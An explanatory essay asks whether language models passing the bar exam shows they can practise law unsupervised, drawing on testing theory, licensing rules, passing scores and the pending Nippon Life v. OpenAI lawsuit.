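# Does passing the bar exam show that a legal AI can practise law unsupervised? Exam scores as evidence of professional competence

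## The bar exam, the law licence and the claim made for AI

In the United States, almost everyone who wants a licence to practise law must first pass a bar exam. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass it too, some with very high marks. People who sell or write about these systems often infer from this that a system that passes should be able to do what a newly licensed lawyer may do.

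Few people say outright that passing the bar exam shows an AI can practise law unsupervised. More often, they report a score and draw a larger conclusion from it. In a press release titled *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (15 March 2026), the legal software company Descrybe announced that its system had correctly answered all 200 questions in the exam's multiple-choice part, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23. The company offered this as evidence of legal reasoning. Aakash Patil, chief executive of the AI start-up Nugen Intelligence, drew a broader conclusion when a system called Court Easy AI passed two editions of India's national bar exam, scoring 87% and 73.1% where about 45% was enough. In a company announcement carried by ThePrint, he said the result shows that "reliable AI can be built for domains where precision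 and trust are critical". In *Generative AI is now capable of grading law school exams; what's next?*, Victor Li of the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, wrote that an AI would probably graduate at the top of its law school class and get a six-figure job at a large firm.

However, Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor who tested OpenAI's early models on bar questions, insisted in Illinois Tech's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers* (2023) that the tools still need a "human in the loop".

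In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in Chicago over a claimant's alleged use of the chatbot in place of a lawyer. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in January 2024, showed ChatGPT her lawyer's letters, dismissed the lawyer, and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings to try to reopen the matter. According to National Law Review, the complaint contrasts the bar exam score of 297 that OpenAI had publicised with the fact that no US jurisdiction has admitted ChatGPT to practise. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, an essay on the case, describes the exam publicity as a claim about capability "that invited reliance". OpenAI responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*.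 The case was still pending when Kalish (2026) reviewed it in October in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. The account of events is therefore the insurer's, and no court has found that an exam score influenced Dela Torre's actions.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, choosing each next piece according to patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or an e-mail account, and set to work towards a goal over many steps. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. With the right tools, it can send letters and file documents as well as draft them.

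OpenAI's lawyers describe ChatGPT to the court in similar terms, as a system that predicts the most appropriate sequence of words, and argue that such a system cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Kalish objects that this argument is inconsistent with OpenAI's praise of the product as a help to people who represent themselves. We can't judge much about ChatGPT's competence from this description, since a system that predicts words may write a good brief or a bad one, and somebody has to read the brief to find out which.

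### What candidates have to do

Each state runs its own bar exam, but most of the material comes from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit in Wisconsin that develops exam content for 54 of the 56 US jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, D.C. and several territories). Many of them give its complete package, the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which appeals to candidates because they can transfer their scores. Under the rules in The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*, a UBE jurisdiction accepts a score from elsewhere that meets its own passing standard, even if the candidate failed to meet the standard where they sat the exam. Some states use a different format. California's exam has five one-hour essays, one 90-minute performance test and 200 multiple-choice questions, according to a California Senate bill analysis.

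The UBE takes 12 hours over two days. Half of that time goes to the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions in two sittings of 100, or one minute and 48 seconds per question. The questions cover civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property, and torts (wrongs such as negligence for which a person can sue). According to NCBE (2026), the MBE is meant to test how far a candidate can apply fundamental legal principles and legal reasoning to a given set of facts. In July 2026, 44,472 people took the MBE.

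Candidates spend the other six hours writing. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) consists of six 30-minute essays on much the same subjects, plus business associations. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) consists of two tasks, which together take three hours according to *Uniform Bar Examination*, a guide for students from SMU's law school. *UBE Overview*, from the exam-preparation company BARBRI, explains that the candidate receives a "library" of cases, statutes or rules, some of them irrelevant, and has to pull out the principles needed for an assigned piece of lawyer's work. Because the library supplies the law, the MPT does not test whether candidates have memorised it.

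NCBE scores the multiple-choice part, the MBE, and the jurisdictions grade the written parts. NCBE then converts the written marks to the MBE's scale and combines the scores into a total out of 400. The MBE counts for 50% of the total, the essays for 30% and the performance tasks for 20%. Each jurisdiction sets its own passing score. Descrybe's perfect 200 covers only the MBE, which is worth half the marks and requires no writing.

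Human candidates work without books, notes or an internet connection, apart from the libraries in the MPT. The legal scholars Merritt and Bilek emphasised this in Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT almost passed the bar but competent lawyers do much more*, which appeared before any model had passed. They predicted that people would still need two full days to barely pass, while the next ChatGPT would beat them in under an hour. They argued that licensing should assess what competent lawyers do, which includes drawing out facts and goals from clients, finding new lines of research and solving many-sided problems.

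### The NextGen exam

A replacement for the UBE now goes some way in that direction. Ten jurisdictions that had used the MBE gave the first NextGen UBE in July 2026: six states (Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Missouri, Maryland and Connecticut), three US territories (Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands) and the Pacific nation of Palau. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed it. Another 647 in Washington could not, because of an infrastructure failure at their venue. The older exam, which NCBE now calls the legacy UBE, continues alongside the new one until February 2028.

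The new exam consists of three sections of three hours. Each has the same make-up, which Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, set out as 40 standalone multiple-choice questions, two "integrated question sets" and one performance task. An integrated set gives the candidate one story and several questions about it, some multiple-choice and some calling for a short or medium-length written answer, often with documents such as a police report attached. NCBE's *What is the scoring breakdown for the NextGen UBE?* supplies the weights. Over the whole exam the comparison looks like this:

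| | Legacy UBE | NextGen UBE |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | 12 hours over two days | 9 hours over a day and a half |
| Standalone multiple choice | 200 questions, 50% | 120 questions, 49% |
| Essays | 6, 30% | none |
| Integrated question sets | none | 6, 21% |
| Performance tasks | 2, 20% | 3, 30% |
| Score | up to 400 | one score from 500 to 750 |

The weight of standalone multiple-choice questions has hardly changed, but performance tasks now count for more and essays for less.

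The content has changed more than the weights. NCBE drew it from a practice analysis, a systematic study of what lawyers do in their first three years of practice. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test Demonstrates Strong Performance Across Full NextGen Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight areas of law and seven skills, including legal research, negotiation and counselling clients. Candidates also depend less on memory. According to NCBE's *Preparing for the NextGen UBE*, they receive the statutes, regulations and cases they need for some subjects. This currently applies to family law and to trusts and estates.

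The new exam is closer to practice than its predecessor, but candidates still show skill in counselling a client by choosing or typing answers on a laptop in a supervised room, with no client present. The best-known AI results, including the score of 297, come from the older exam.

### What a licence is, and what it is not

The highest court in each jurisdiction controls admission to the bar, and passing the exam is only one of its conditions. California law, as summarised by a state Assembly committee, requires a pass "among other qualifications". Elsewhere, too, an applicant normally needs a law degree and must pass a character check. Most states also require a pass in a separate test on lawyers' professional conduct. Once admitted, a lawyer can lose the licence for misconduct.

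These rules assume that the practitioner is human. New York's ban on unlicensed practice applies only to "natural persons", as Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* points out. A bill there would therefore have courts ask whether a chatbot's output would have broken the rule if a person had produced it. The article considers this fiction unworkable, and the bill's reliance on it shows how poorly the idea of a licence fits software.

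A licence has a narrower purpose than its prestige suggests. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, a chapter in the standard handbook on educational testing, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) distinguish three uses of a test that people confuse in everyday talk. One use is licensing, in which a public authority checks that a newcomer has reached minimum competence, the level of knowledge and skill below which a new practitioner would put clients at risk. The licence is compulsory, and the exam score has no further use once a candidate has passed.

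Employers use hiring tests to rank applicants, and want the higher scorer to be the better worker. Margolis and colleagues write that licensing exam scores, by contrast, "are not designed to predict successful performance on the job", or to separate applicants who have all met the minimum. They compare a licensing exam in hiring to a driving licence for a delivery driver. The firm requires the licence, then chooses its driver on other grounds.

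Certification is usually voluntary and shows more advanced competence than a licence does. A doctor with a state licence may practise medicine in general, and can then train further and sit a specialty board's exam to become, say, a board-certified plastic surgeon. In some states, lawyers can earn a similar certificate in family law or criminal law.

Licences, certificates and hiring tests sometimes overlap. Teachers' "certification" is often compulsory, which makes it a licence. In *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2002), a New York case that Margolis and colleagues discuss, the court treated a licensing requirement for teachers as, in effect, a hiring test, because teachers' jobs and promotions depended on the result. Margolis and colleagues accept that a licensing exam is related to the job, since its developers start from what practice requires in order to link the two. But they argue only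 that a passing score shows that a person has met the minimum.

People discussing AI and the bar exam often read a licensing score as though it came from one of the other kinds of test. Li's six-figure job is a conclusion about hiring. Enjuris, a legal marketing site, reports that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of those who sat the exam, "meaning it scored better than 90 percent of lawyers". That treats the exam as a ranking of the profession, but the comparison is with candidates, many of whom are not yet lawyers and some of whom will fail. A very high score may well be informative about a model, but it carries no extra weight in the licensing decision, because a candidate one point above the pass mark gets the same licence as one a hundred points above it.

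### Four claims

People who cite a bar exam pass may be making any of the following four claims, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. **The model passes the exam.** This is a statement about a score. Anyone can dispute how the testers ran the exam or graded the essays, but the claim goes no further than the exam itself.

2. **The model knows basic law and can apply it.** For human candidates, this is roughly what NCBE says the MBE measures. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein goes beyond the basics in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI & The Law*, judging frontier models "better than the median lawyer" in raw intellectual power. That is still a judgement about ability, and it leaves open what anyone should let the models do.

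3. **The model can do entry-level legal tasks that a lawyer then checks.** In March 2023 the legal technology company Casetext presented its assistant CoCounsel, built on GPT-4, as a "professional-level solution" for lawyers and their clients. Above the Law replied at the time that a bar exam pass does not make the engine ready to replace real lawyers, which is fair, though a tool for lawyers need not replace them. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 draws the line at about this point. Under its terms, as California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) summarises them, lawyers may use generative AI if they take reasonable steps to verify what it produces, but "shall not delegate the practice of law" to it.

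4. **The model can practise unsupervised.** Unsupervised practice means giving legal advice or producing legal work for clients without a qualified person checking it before it takes effect. Dela Torre, on Nippon's account, relied on ChatGPT in this way. An agent that can file documents by itself makes the words "before it takes effect" more pressing, since there may be no pause in which anybody could look.

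The largest gap lies between claims 3 and 4. Suppose a system drafts ten contracts and makes a serious mistake in one. If a lawyer reads all ten and catches the mistake, the system may still save a good deal of time. Without the lawyer, a client signs the bad contract. The drafts are the same in both cases, so evidence good enough for claim 3 can fall well short of supporting claim 4. A lawyer may not always catch the mistake, and a fluent draft may make it harder to spot.

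A law graduate who passes the bar exam and meets the other conditions may advise clients unsupervised as soon as they are admitted, which is why the exam looks like such good evidence for claim 4. But the court that admits the graduate relies on more than the score. It knows that the candidate has been through law school and a character check, and it can later take the licence away. It can also assume that a person who reasons well about an exam question will reason similarly about a client's problem. A model's exam score comes with few of these other assurances.

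## Validity: the chain of inferences from an exam score to a licence

When a court decides whether to license a law graduate, it relies partly on a bar exam score. Testing specialists use the term validity for how well the evidence supports using a score in this way. Their standard definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidelines that three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists have published jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The 2014 edition, which Shepard (2016) quotes and defends, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

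The definition ties validity to an interpretation and a use, so no test is valid in itself. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024), in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, give the example of a bathroom scale, which measures weight well but does not measure competence to practise law. Similarly, evidence that bar exam scores are suitable for licensing does not show that they are suitable for hiring. By the conventions of the field, whoever proposes a new use has to justify it.

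Testers used to sort tests by type and require a different kind of validity for each. An achievement test needed the right content, while scores on an aptitude test had to correlate with later results. Shepard dates the rejection of this scheme to reforms that began in the 1970s. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), published the most influential statement of the newer view in 1989. He treated validity as a single judgement on all the evidence, and extended it beyond the conclusions people draw from a score to include the actions they take because of it. He also described two general ways a score can mislead: the test may leave out part of what it should measure, or it may pick up something irrelevant, such as handwriting.

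Some theorists still object that the definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard replies that people design tests for particular purposes and should check them against those purposes.

### From one answer to a licence

Messick's account left testers with a great deal of evidence to collect and little advice on where to start. Michael Kane, who was NCBE's director of research for eight years, suggested that they first write down every inference between the candidate's performance and the final decision, then look for evidence on each, putting most effort into the inferences most open to doubt. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to Kane's method for medical educators, lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and "implications", meaning the decision about the candidate.

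A hypothetical candidate, Joan, is working on one of the two performance tasks in the MPT. Her file contains a letter from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. The library holds a statute and three cases, one of them irrelevant. Joan has 90 minutes to write a memo on whether the tenant can get her money back.

Scoring turns the memo into a mark, on the assumption that the mark reflects how well Joan did the task under the same conditions as everyone else. The usual evidence for this is procedural. Kane (2009) recommends that examiners write the scoring rules in advance, preferably with an outline of a satisfactory answer, and train graders to apply them consistently. He says graders should look for sound use of legal principles on the facts, and sees little point in penalising spelling, since candidates under time pressure produce rough first drafts. Examiners can also check whether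 two graders give the same memo the same mark. But suppose Joan argues well from a case that the outline overlooks, and the grader gives her nothing for it. A second grader with the same outline would make the same mistake, so checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

Even a fair mark describes only one memo. Generalization is the inference from Joan's marks on these questions to how she would do on any comparable set, on another day and with other graders. The examiners' main evidence for it is reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how consistently a test ranks the same candidates. Kane gives about 0.9 for the MBE and about 0.7 for the written part of a typical bar exam. For decisions this serious, he expects at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. The written part falls short by itself, but the two parts combined reach the low 0.90s.

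Generalization can fail because people who do one professional task well often do a similar one badly, which testers call task specificity. *The Role of Licensure Tests* (Kane, 2005) describes how the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside assessment of medical students. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, their ratings agreed no better than chance. Similarly, a bar candidate may write a good memo because she knows the subject from volunteering at a housing clinic. With only two performance tasks, examiners have little chance to find out whether she would do as well on other subjects, so they depend on the 200 multiple-choice questions for a stable score. The tasks that look most like legal work take the longest, so an exam has room for only a few.

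Extrapolation is the inference from exam performance to legal practice. It assumes that a person who can apply legal knowledge to a written problem can also apply it for a client, and that a person who can't do the first can't do the second. Examiners support this mainly through the exam's content. They find out what new lawyers do, choose the parts where mistakes would hurt someone, and ask experts to review the questions. Joan's task shows how extrapolation can still fail, because her file contained every fact she needed. A real tenant might not mention a text message in which she agreed to give up the deposit, and Joan's memo doesn't show whether she would think to ask. Margolis and colleagues write that testing organisations find scoring and generalization much easier to support than extrapolation and the use of the result. Even medicine, where research on the question has gone furthest,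 has few definitive measures of how practitioners perform.

Finally, the jurisdiction compares Joan's total with its passing score. This decision assumes that the passing score is high enough to protect clients and low enough to let in people who could serve them. Most of the evidence for this comes from practitioners' judgements about what level of performance is good enough. The decision can be wrong even if every mark is right. Since the two performance tasks carry only 20% of the UBE total, Joan could write two poor memos and still pass on the strength of her other answers. Kane defends adding up scores this way, because a rule requiring a pass in every part is only as consistent as its least reliable part and would fail competent people by accident. But a client can't tell from Joan's pass whether she writes good memos. If she meets the other conditions, the court admits her.

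### Why every inference has to hold

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for a weakness in another. An exam could be graded flawlessly and have high reliability, yet test matters that no lawyer deals with. Kane compares such consistency to that of a stopped watch.

Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner is 90% confident in each of the four inferences, provided that the earlier ones hold. Confidence in the whole argument is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If confidence in extrapolation drops to 50%, the total drops to about 36%. Complete confidence in the scoring, the generalization and the passing score would raise it only to 50%. Nobody has real figures for a bar exam, but the example illustrates why it is most useful to work on the most doubtful inference first.

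A stronger claim requires more inferences, or more support for the existing ones. Kane therefore advises testers to claim no more than the decision requires. An examiner can say that Joan is able to apply basic contract law to a set of facts if there is evidence of how she answers contract questions. Saying that she will serve her clients well for the next five years also requires evidence about her diligence, her health and the firm she joins.

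The four claims people make about AI and the bar exam also differ in how many of these inferences they need. The claim that a model passed requires only that the scoring be right. The claim that it knows basic law and can apply it also requires generalization, because it covers more than the questions the model was asked. The claim that it can do entry-level legal tasks requires extrapolation as well, whether or not a lawyer checks the results. The claim that it can practise unsupervised further requires a decision that the mistakes nobody catches will be few and mild enough to accept.

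### What a practice analysis can support

For human candidates, much of the evidence for extrapolation comes from practice analyses. NCBE finished one in 2012 but, according to The Bar Examiner, its Testing Task Force decided that the profession had changed and that it needed current data. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* presents the new analysis, a national survey. The survey was the second phase of a three-year study that began with listening sessions to gather opinions of the existing exam.

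The developers prepared the survey between October 2018 and July 2019. They first reviewed information on the profession and drafted lists of tasks that new lawyers typically perform. According to IAALS's *Bar Examiners Task Force Releases Phase 2 Report on National Practice Analysis*, the survey drew nearly 15,000 valid responses from 56 jurisdictions. Only 21% of them, or roughly 3,100, came from new lawyers, and the rest came from more experienced lawyers who had directly supervised new ones. Respondents answered questions about their areas of practice, the tasks that new lawyers perform, and the knowledge, skills and abilities involved.

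Exam developers use such a survey to infer from lawyers' work what the exam should test. If new lawyers in many kinds of practice have to deal with contract disputes, and can't do so without knowing when a contract is binding, then developers have grounds to test that rule. A task's frequency isn't enough to justify testing it, since new lawyers also spend time on scheduling and record keeping. Kane wants the exam to concentrate on activities where a mistake has consequences, and borrows a category from medicine, problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed". Practitioners and professors then judge whether the questions represent the field. Kane (2012) notes that the *Standards* recommend this kind of evidence for licensing exams, mainly because nobody can measure the professional work of people who were refused a licence.

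A panel of experts can agree that new lawyers need to know when a contract is binding, and that a certain question covers this. But however many experts read the question, they can't tell from it whether people who answer correctly handle contracts better than people who don't. Finding that out requires looking at those people's work. A survey of tasks may also fail to distinguish good lawyers from bad ones, because it describes what lawyers do in general and both may do much the same things.

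A practice analysis also doesn't guarantee that the exam will follow it. NCBE's own research emphasised legal research, fact investigation, client counselling and problem solving, but Merritt and colleagues point out that the UBE leaves out key skills behind those tasks. It also makes candidates memorise many legal rules, although research suggests that new lawyers don't need to work from memory and that doing so can be dangerous. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) argued that the exam tests both too much and too little. The NextGen exam answers part of this criticism by including research and counselling questions and requiring less memorisation.

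Merritt had looked for a better account of minimum competence in *Building a Better Bar* (2020), a study with Logan Cornett. They convened 50 focus groups of new lawyers and supervisors in 18 places across the United States, and derived 12 "building blocks" from the discussions. Six concern legal thinking and its expression:

- understanding legal processes and where law comes from
- grasping the basic concepts of many subjects
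- interpreting legal materials
- spotting legal issues
- doing research
- communicating as a lawyer does

The other six have more to do with conduct, clients and work:

- behaving professionally and following the rules of conduct
- dealing effectively with clients
- seeing the "big picture" of a client's matter
- managing a workload responsibly
- coping with stress
- continuing to learn without a teacher

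Current bar exams test fewer than half of the twelve competencies, by Merritt and colleagues' count. Like the survey, however, focus groups collect lawyers' beliefs about what beginners need, but don't compare the work of beginners who have those competencies with the work of those who lack them.

### The dispute over prediction

Researchers could go beyond opinion by following candidates into practice and checking whether those with higher scores do better work. Kane argues that a licensing exam doesn't need this evidence because it isn't meant to predict such differences.

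Kane reached that position by comparing three ways to judge whether someone is ready to practise. The first is to watch candidates do real legal work. But different supervisors would apply different standards, a candidate's race, age or accent might sway them, and they would probably keep beginners away from the riskiest cases. The second is to use the exam to predict performance in practice, as employers do with hiring tests. This would require a fair measure of good lawyering across every kind of practice, and the figures that are easy to get, such as income and awards, are poor measures of service to clients. Kane prefers the third way, which is to test a limited set of abilities without which a lawyer would endanger clients.

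On this reading, the exam measures knowledge and skills that are necessary but not sufficient for good practice. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it isn't enough to make a lawyer effective. Good practice also takes honesty, conscientiousness and skill with people, which the exam does not measure. Kane (2009) therefore denies that a licence predicts how well its holder will perform, and does not assume that candidates with higher scores will do better.

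Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, gave a similar reply in the same issue of The Bar Examiner to a complaint that research on the bar exam had neglected prediction. Like Kane, she doubted that anyone could define and measure success across the profession, and she noted that candidates who fail never practise. She added that a disappointing result would be hard to interpret. If many licensed lawyers proved poor, the reason might be that the passing score was too low, not that the exam was flawed. Lawyers who know the law well also let clients down because they are disorganised, dishonest or drinking too much, and the exam is not meant to detect those problems.

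Case offered expert review of the questions, trials of new written questions on recently licensed lawyers, and correlations, rather than evidence that scores predict performance in practice. Bar exam scores correlate with law school grades and with scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and the parts of the bar exam correlate with one another. These correlations are weak evidence about practice because they would be much the same if all these tests measured a talent for exams.

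Critics such as Merritt and colleagues agree that independent measures of lawyers' competence hardly exist. Merritt and colleagues write that you can check a bathroom scale with a standard weight, but there is no standard unit of attorney competence. The critics still don't think this difficulty excuses the exam, because a state that keeps people out of a profession until they pass assumes some connection between passing and the work, and that assumption needs evidence like any other claim.

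Kane's own wording supports them here. He writes that candidates with low scores will have "substantial difficulties performing adequately in practice". The state acts on this prediction when it turns a candidate away. He disclaims the further prediction that those who pass will do well, or that the best scorers will do best. His position is narrower and easier to defend than a refusal to predict anything, but it still needs evidence about the people who fail.

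How much evidence we need depends on which failing candidates we have in mind. We don't need a study to show that a lawyer who has never heard of deadlines for suing will cause some clients to lose their claims. It is much less clear that clients would be harmed by a candidate who missed the passing score by a few points because she forgot rules she would have looked up in practice. The exam result matters most for candidates near the passing score, where expert opinion about what is "necessary" is least reliable.

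Studies in medicine provide partial evidence linking exams to practice. Margolis and colleagues cite research from Quebec in which doctors' scores on licensing and certification exams were related, over four to seven years, to the quality of their preventive care and disease management. They also report that certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones, who may still practise. These findings are correlations, and doctors who score well may differ from others in many ways, but they provide evidence about practice that a panel of experts reading exam questions could not. A study of Nevada lawyers has attempted something similar in law.

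According to Margolis and colleagues, Kane replies that correlating exam scores with a measure of performance only creates the need to validate that measure. Disciplinary records, for example, may reflect honesty more than legal knowledge. This is a good reason to distrust any single measure, but a weaker reason not to study such correlations, because similar results from several imperfect measures would be hard to dismiss.

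The critics' case also has a gap. Much of it lists abilities that the exam doesn't test, which Kane can accept because he never said the exam was sufficient. The complaint about memorisation is a stronger objection. If a lawyer can safely look up a rule, then knowing it by heart isn't necessary for good practice, and a candidate who fails because they haven't memorised it may not endanger anyone.

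Merritt and colleagues propose another route to the licence, in which graduates work under supervision and examiners assess what they produce. Using data from more than 4,000 California graduates and lawyers, they argue that this would cover more of what lawyers do. But they acknowledge that the data contain no information on reliability, which is where bedside assessments in medicine failed. Supervised practice may well make extrapolation easier to defend but generalization harder. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since Kane and Case worked for the organisation that produces the exam, and Merritt and her co-authors advocate alternatives to it.

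### What follows from a fail and from a pass

If Kane is right that certain knowledge is necessary for good practice, a candidate who lacks it can't practise well, so a fail is a reason to refuse a licence to the extent that the exam detects this lack. A pass is less informative. It removes one reason for doubt, but a candidate who has the knowledge may still practise badly.

Competent practice requires legal knowledge, but it requires passing the exam only indirectly, because the exam is a test of that knowledge. Someone can know enough law and still fail because of nerves or lack of time. Wisconsin and New Hampshire admit some graduates on the basis of their work at law schools in the state, without a conventional bar exam, which would make no sense if the exam were indispensable.

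A pass is still evidence of competence, but how strong that evidence is depends on who takes the exam. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 70 know enough law, and 60 of those 70 also have everything else that good practice takes. A client who chooses at random from all 100 has a 60% chance of getting a good lawyer. If the exam identifies the 70 without error, a client who chooses at random from those who passed has a 60 in 70 chance, or about 86%.

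Now take another 100 candidates. Again 70 know enough law, but only 20 of them have the other qualities. The exam gives the same results, with 70 passes and 30 fails. This time it raises a client's chance of getting a good lawyer from 20% to about 29% (20 in 70). In both groups, none of the 30 who failed would have been good lawyers.

A client can't tell from exam results how often candidates with the legal knowledge also have the other abilities needed for practice. For law graduates, the court's other requirements give some reason to expect that the two often go together. Anyone who wants to rely on a language model's pass has to find out separately how often they do.

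## What a pass certifies: passing scores, measurement error and pass rates

In that example, the exam sorted the two groups of 100 candidates without error. On a real bar exam, some people pass who shouldn't, and others fail who shouldn't. To count those errors, we need to know what the passing score is and who set it.

### How experts set a passing score

To set a passing score, examiners ask a panel of experts what a minimally competent candidate would score. This imaginary candidate knows just enough law to practise without putting clients at risk. For the NextGen exam, more than 80 panellists from 43 jurisdictions spent two days learning to picture such a candidate, according to NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025).

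A common way to collect their judgements is the Angoff method, named after the testing specialist William Angoff. Panellists go through the exam question by question and estimate the chance that the minimally competent candidate would answer each one correctly. It helps to picture 100 such people and ask how many would get it right. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score that panellist expects from the candidate, and the average over the whole panel becomes the proposed passing score. With three panellists and four questions, the estimates might look like this:

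| Question about | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a contract is binding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hearsay evidence | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A deadline for appeal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A right of way over land | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected score out of 4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The three totals average 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. If the panel gave similar estimates for the rest of a 200-question test, the passing score would be 125 correct answers. Usually the panellists then discuss their disagreements, look at how real candidates did on the questions, and estimate again. This version is called a "modified" Angoff. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that its panel used it together with the Hofstee method, in which panellists state the highest and lowest passing scores and failure rates they would accept.

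The arithmetic is precise, but it relies on panellists' guesses about a hypothetical candidate. Panellist B's estimates alone would have set the passing score at 110 correct answers, and panellist A's at 135. People's own position may also affect what passing score they want. In *The Professional Responsibility Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams*, the law professor Howarth (2020) cites a California survey in which 79.8% of 34,295 attorneys wanted to keep the state's passing score, compared with 2.3% of 4,188 applicants. The attorneys know more about practice, but they had already passed, and a high passing score limits their competition.

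NCBE combined its panel's judgements with the results of people who had taken both the old exam and a trial version of the new one, and with calculations of how many would pass at each possible score. A second panel used this evidence to recommend a passing score between 610 and 620, a range that matches the legacy UBE's 260 to 270 point for point. The recommendation is not binding, and each jurisdiction chooses its own passing score. That choice greatly affects how many people pass. Of those who sat the trial exam in October 2024, 65.5% reached 610, but only 52.9% reached 620.

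### The same score in different states

The table below shows the passing scores NCBE lists for the legacy exam and the NextGen passing scores jurisdictions have adopted, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*. Each row pairs a legacy score with the NextGen score NCBE recommends as its equivalent.

| Legacy UBE | Required by | NextGen UBE | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | Alabama, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Utah | 610 | Iowa, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington |
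| 262 | none | 612 | Guam, Palau |
| 264 | Indiana | 614 | Indiana |
| 265 | none | 615 | Northern Mariana Islands; Oregon for July 2026 only |
| 266 | 13 jurisdictions, including New York, New Jersey and Illinois | 616 | Connecticut, Washington, D.C., Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, US Virgin Islands |
| 268 | Michigan | 618 | none so far |
| 270 | 18 jurisdictions, including Texas, Pennsylvania and Colorado | 620 | Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont |

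Wisconsin, which is missing from the legacy list, adopted that exam in March 2026 and accepts transferred scores of 260 or higher, according to NCBE's *News & Resources*. The range used to be wider. NALP's *List of UBE Jurisdictions* (2018) shows passing scores of 280 in Alaska and 276 in Colorado and Maine. All three now require 270. Most jurisdictions have kept the equivalent of their old score for the new exam, but Illinois has moved from 266 to the equivalent of 270.

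Suppose Joan, the candidate who wrote the memo about the tenant's deposit, scores 265 on the legacy exam. She would pass in Minnesota but fail in New York and Texas. Based on the score distribution in The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, about 4,300 of the 46,885 people who took the exam in 2025 scored between 260 and 269, which is high enough to pass in the most lenient states but too low in the strictest.

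Colorado and New Mexico have different passing scores, probably because their courts weigh the same risks differently. It is hard to believe that clients in Colorado need more legal knowledge from their lawyers than clients in New Mexico do. Researchers can estimate how many good and bad lawyers a higher passing score would keep out, but their research can't determine how many good ones it is worth losing to avoid one bad one.

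Courts may also set passing scores for reasons that have little to do with competence. When the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2024) defended lowering its passing score, it pointed out that candidates can transfer UBE scores, and that some neighbouring states required 260 and others 270. Its earlier score of 264 had come from a vote of six to three. Washington's supreme court cut the score to 260 for the state's last legacy exam in February 2026. This made people who had scored 260 to 265 there since July 2020 eligible for admission, though their knowledge of the law had presumably not changed.

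The passing score has serious consequences for the people affected. In December 2026 the Arkansas Supreme Court ordered licence suspensions after investigators found that records wrongly showed 82 people as having passed. A former court official has pleaded not guilty to tampering. Arkansas requires a score of 270, but some of the 82 had scored between 240 and 269, according to NEA Report's *Chief Justice’s Son Among 82 Wrongly Given Passing Scores* (2026). Those with 260 or more would have met the standard in neighbouring Missouri.

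A pass therefore certifies that a candidate reached the passing score set by one court. Expert judgement narrows the choice of passing score to a range of about ten points but does not single out a number within it, so "minimum competence" is partly a matter of policy.

### How far one score can be off

Joan would probably not have scored exactly 265 with different questions or another grader. *Back to Basic Principles* (Case, 2006) describes a "luck factor" of this kind, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

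Testers imagine Joan taking many comparable versions of the exam without learning anything in between. The average of all those scores is her true score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between any single score and that average. It is related to reliability, the figure from 0 to 1 for how consistently an exam ranks candidates, by a simple formula:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

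The standard deviation measures how widely the candidates' scores are spread. If the scores are widely spread and the exam ranks people consistently, luck can account for only a small part of the differences between them.

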